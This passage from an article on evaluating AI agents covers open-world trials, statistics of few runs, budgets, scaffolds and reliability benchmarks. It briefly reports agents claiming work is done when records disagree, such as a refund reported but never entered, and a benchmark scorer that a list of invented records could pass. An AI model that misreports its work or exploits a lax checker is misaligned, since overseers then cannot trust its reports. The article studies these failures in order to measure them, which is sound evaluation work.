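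Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, separate funds for experiments and full access to the web. The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw. But the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

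The agents' main weakness was judgement. On the persona question, the agent settled on a method after five of the 42 hours it had set aside for exploration. Both agents dropped their more ambitious ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. They also had other AI systems review their work, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started over with a new approach.

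OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex instead of OpenClaw, failed in much the same way on the question about tables, although it did find a dataset with a real shift in it. This makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failure. But the result applies to models from mid-2026, and it doesn't cover Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5. Kirgis and colleagues could not test it because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. By November, Bennett was using the newer Opus 5.5 for everyday work.

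The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. The team tried to limit any bias by publishing the reviews and recording predictions from twelve colleagues in advance. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors, but this prediction was wrong.

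### How much a handful of trials can establish

One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. An evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is above 5 per cent, because an agent with a lower rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on a single attempt. The app trial therefore shows that an agent can get through Apple's review, but it gives very little evidence of how often an agent would do so.

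By the same arithmetic, two rejections in two attempts would be compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 78 per cent, because the chance of two rejections would then be 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.05. The grades and logs are more informative than the number of rejections. A score of 1 out of 6 is far from acceptance, and similar mistakes appeared in all five runs, including two pilots.

Ranking agents takes many runs. To tell an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs about 80 runs of each for a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At $1,000 a run, that would cost about $160,000. Kapoor and colleagues accept that variation between runs can be larger than the difference between agents, and they don't recommend open-world evaluations for ranking. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that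 performance varied substantially from run to run in tests of seven frontier models on 36 long research and development tasks.

Another objection is that these trials show an agent at its best. If an agent succeeds with probability p and gets k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds on 10 per cent of independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20, so an agent that usually fails can still produce an impressive demonstration. Kapoor and colleagues reply that they are looking for early warnings, since something that works today only under favourable conditions may soon be common. This argument is convincing for app-store spam, because a spammer can discard the failures. It is less useful to a company that wants an agent to process every invoice. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success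 rates per dollar or over many attempts where evaluators can afford it.

The log of even one run can be too long to read. *Transect* (2026) presents software for following such logs and applies it to one of the CRUX research runs. That run generated 13 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, and 89 per cent of them came from sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated work. A reader who followed only the main agent would have missed most of what happened. Publishing the logs lets other people look for what the evaluators overlooked, though they may not find it.

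Finally, the environment changes between trials. An agent that repeats a task a year later may find an answer on the web that did not exist before. For example, the persona paper has since come out, and a new agent with web access could read it. The trials can also change the environment. If Apple tightens its review because of the CRUX warning, even a better agent could do worse on the same task next year.

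Evaluators could rerun the old agent alongside the new one, which also works for updated games, as long as the old model is still available. That doubles the cost and doesn't help if the answer is now online. For research questions, they can switch to new unpublished papers, but then one year's questions may be harder than another's.

### Live and refreshed tests

Some tests fall between the standard benchmark and the single long trial, keeping automatic scores but using more realistic or more recent tasks. ClawBench tests everyday online tasks on live websites. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车* (2026), gives 33 per cent as the headline result. A live site includes pop-ups and odd forms that a simulated one would leave out, but its owner can redesign it overnight. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that scores on web benchmarks have depended on how often agents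 ran into CAPTCHAs. If an agent's score changes by a few points from one month to the next, the cause may therefore be the websites rather than the agent.

ShellBench tests agents in copies of messy workspaces instead of online. The OpenClaw Foundation released it in November 2026 with 100 everyday tasks, which agents receive as short requests in workspaces full of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that agents with leading models failed to complete four in ten tasks on average. The copied files stay the same unless somebody edits them, so later agents can be tested in the same workspaces, but the tasks can leak like any others.

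*ASIWorld* (2026) evaluates agents that forage, build, fight and trade in an online world. The developers keep adding regions and rules to this world, but they freeze a copy for each evaluation season and test every agent on that copy, so scores are comparable only within a season. Each run lasts seven hours, and agents choose their own goals after ten introductory lessons. An agent that spends its time on a 37-piece shelter has less time to explore dungeons, so even two runs in the same season can give quite different impressions of one agent's abilities.

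### Token budgets

A language-model agent can usually solve more tasks if it is allowed to generate more text, try more approaches and check its work more often. Its score therefore depends on its budget, which evaluators may set in tokens, money or time. Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of tasks on a budget of $1 per task and 55 per cent on $20, while agent B solves 35 per cent and 75 per cent. A is better on the small budget and B on the large one, so a table that reported only one budget would give a misleading picture of both agents.

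Agents may manage a fixed budget or deadline badly. In the CRUX research trial, both Opus 4.8 agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance and had instructions to use what was left. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper.

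Whether this counts against the agent depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Managing money and time is part of a real research project, so a test of independent work should include it. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do with a full budget can prompt it to continue. Kirgis and colleagues mention that, according to a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, people did this for GPT-5.5 whenever it stopped early. Its result is not directly comparable with that of an agent that worked without such prompts.

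Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money alone would have been enough to fix the research papers. More reasoning at each step did help, since agents in pilot runs with reasoning switched off read less of the literature and wrote much worse papers. A fixed dollar budget buys more tokens when prices fall, so evaluators who want to repeat a trial later should record tokens as well as cost.

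### The software around the model

A model can open a file or visit a website only through software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls when it is called again. In the paper that Bennett describes, a small, cheap model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, solved 84.2 per cent of the 100 hard LiveCodeBench problems on its own. It solved 93.0 per cent in a loop where one copy acted as manager and others as workers, at a cost of $5.76 per pass through the problems. Fable 5 solved 90.4 per cent at $61.11 per pass.

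The 8.8-point gain measures what the loop adds to this model. The 2.6-point lead over Fable 5 is weaker evidence, because a gap that small on 100 problems could be chance and Fable 5 had only a single call. A fairer comparison would put both models in the loop.

In an extreme case, the software can do the whole task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The agent has to download trade records page by page from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

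The scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the list, which were the steps the benchmark was supposed to test. The scorer was also faulty because it checked whether the submission had the right form and matched the agent's own description of it, but never compared it with the true records. A list of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct list.

Zhang and colleagues changed both parts. They left the decisions to the model and scored the list by

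F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R the share of true records that the agent submitted. Eight models that had been almost indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 for Fable 5 to 0 for two older open models. Correcting only the scorer would have left them tied, because the scaffold produced the same list whichever model was inside it. Leaving the decisions to the model but keeping the old scorer would have hidden many of its mistakes. The zeros need some care, since the models now also had to write out the whole list themselves, and a weak model may have failed at this copying rather than at the decisions.

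Scaffolds affect results on other benchmarks too, though ComtradeBench is an unusually bad case. On τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, Zhang and colleagues found that switching between the benchmark's own four scaffolds moved one model's average reward by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of models. They suggest that a benchmark should either let the model make the decisions it is meant to test or present its score as a result for the whole system. A company that will use the same scaffold may well prefer the whole-system score.

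Scaffolds also change over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a comparison of its scores from before and after that date mixes the effects of better models and better software. Adding software can also make agents perform worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* keeps the model fixed and adds tools, written skills or specialist sub-agents in stages, over 17 sequences with a total of 802 tasks. After these additions, agents failed some tasks that they had solved before. In the worst case, where the additions were sub-agents, backward transfer was −34.7 per cent. Having more options to choose from was enough to cause a decline that resembles the forgetting in task sequences, even though the model's parameters had not changed and it carried nothing over from earlier tasks.

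### Repeated runs

An agent's average score across tasks doesn't show whether it is dependable. ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test from October 2026, measures whether an agent can do the same task twenty times in a row. Kundu (2026) explains in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* that the test also grades the records an agent leaves behind and ignores what the agent says about its work. An agent that reports a refund but never enters it in the database fails.

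If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of succeeding in all twenty attempts is p^20. This is 12 per cent for p = 0.9 and 82 per cent for p = 0.99. An agent needs a success rate of about 97 per cent per attempt to have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in all twenty.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in the share of tasks they solve every time. Suppose one agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, while another has a 90 per cent chance of solving each task. Over twenty attempts at each task, the first agent solves 90 per cent of the tasks every time, and the second only about 12 per cent. The first agent is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

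Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in their corrected benchmark when they varied the random seed that determines the faults in the download service. GPT-4o had the fifth-best average of the eight models, but its worst score was 0. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. The worst score is more useful than the average to someone who has to repair the damage after a bad run. Because more runs give a model more chances to fail badly, evaluators should compare worst scores only over equal numbers of runs.

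Repeated runs, like any fixed test, cover only one set of conditions. Twenty successes in one afternoon are weak evidence that an agent will succeed next month if the company has changed its refund rules by then.
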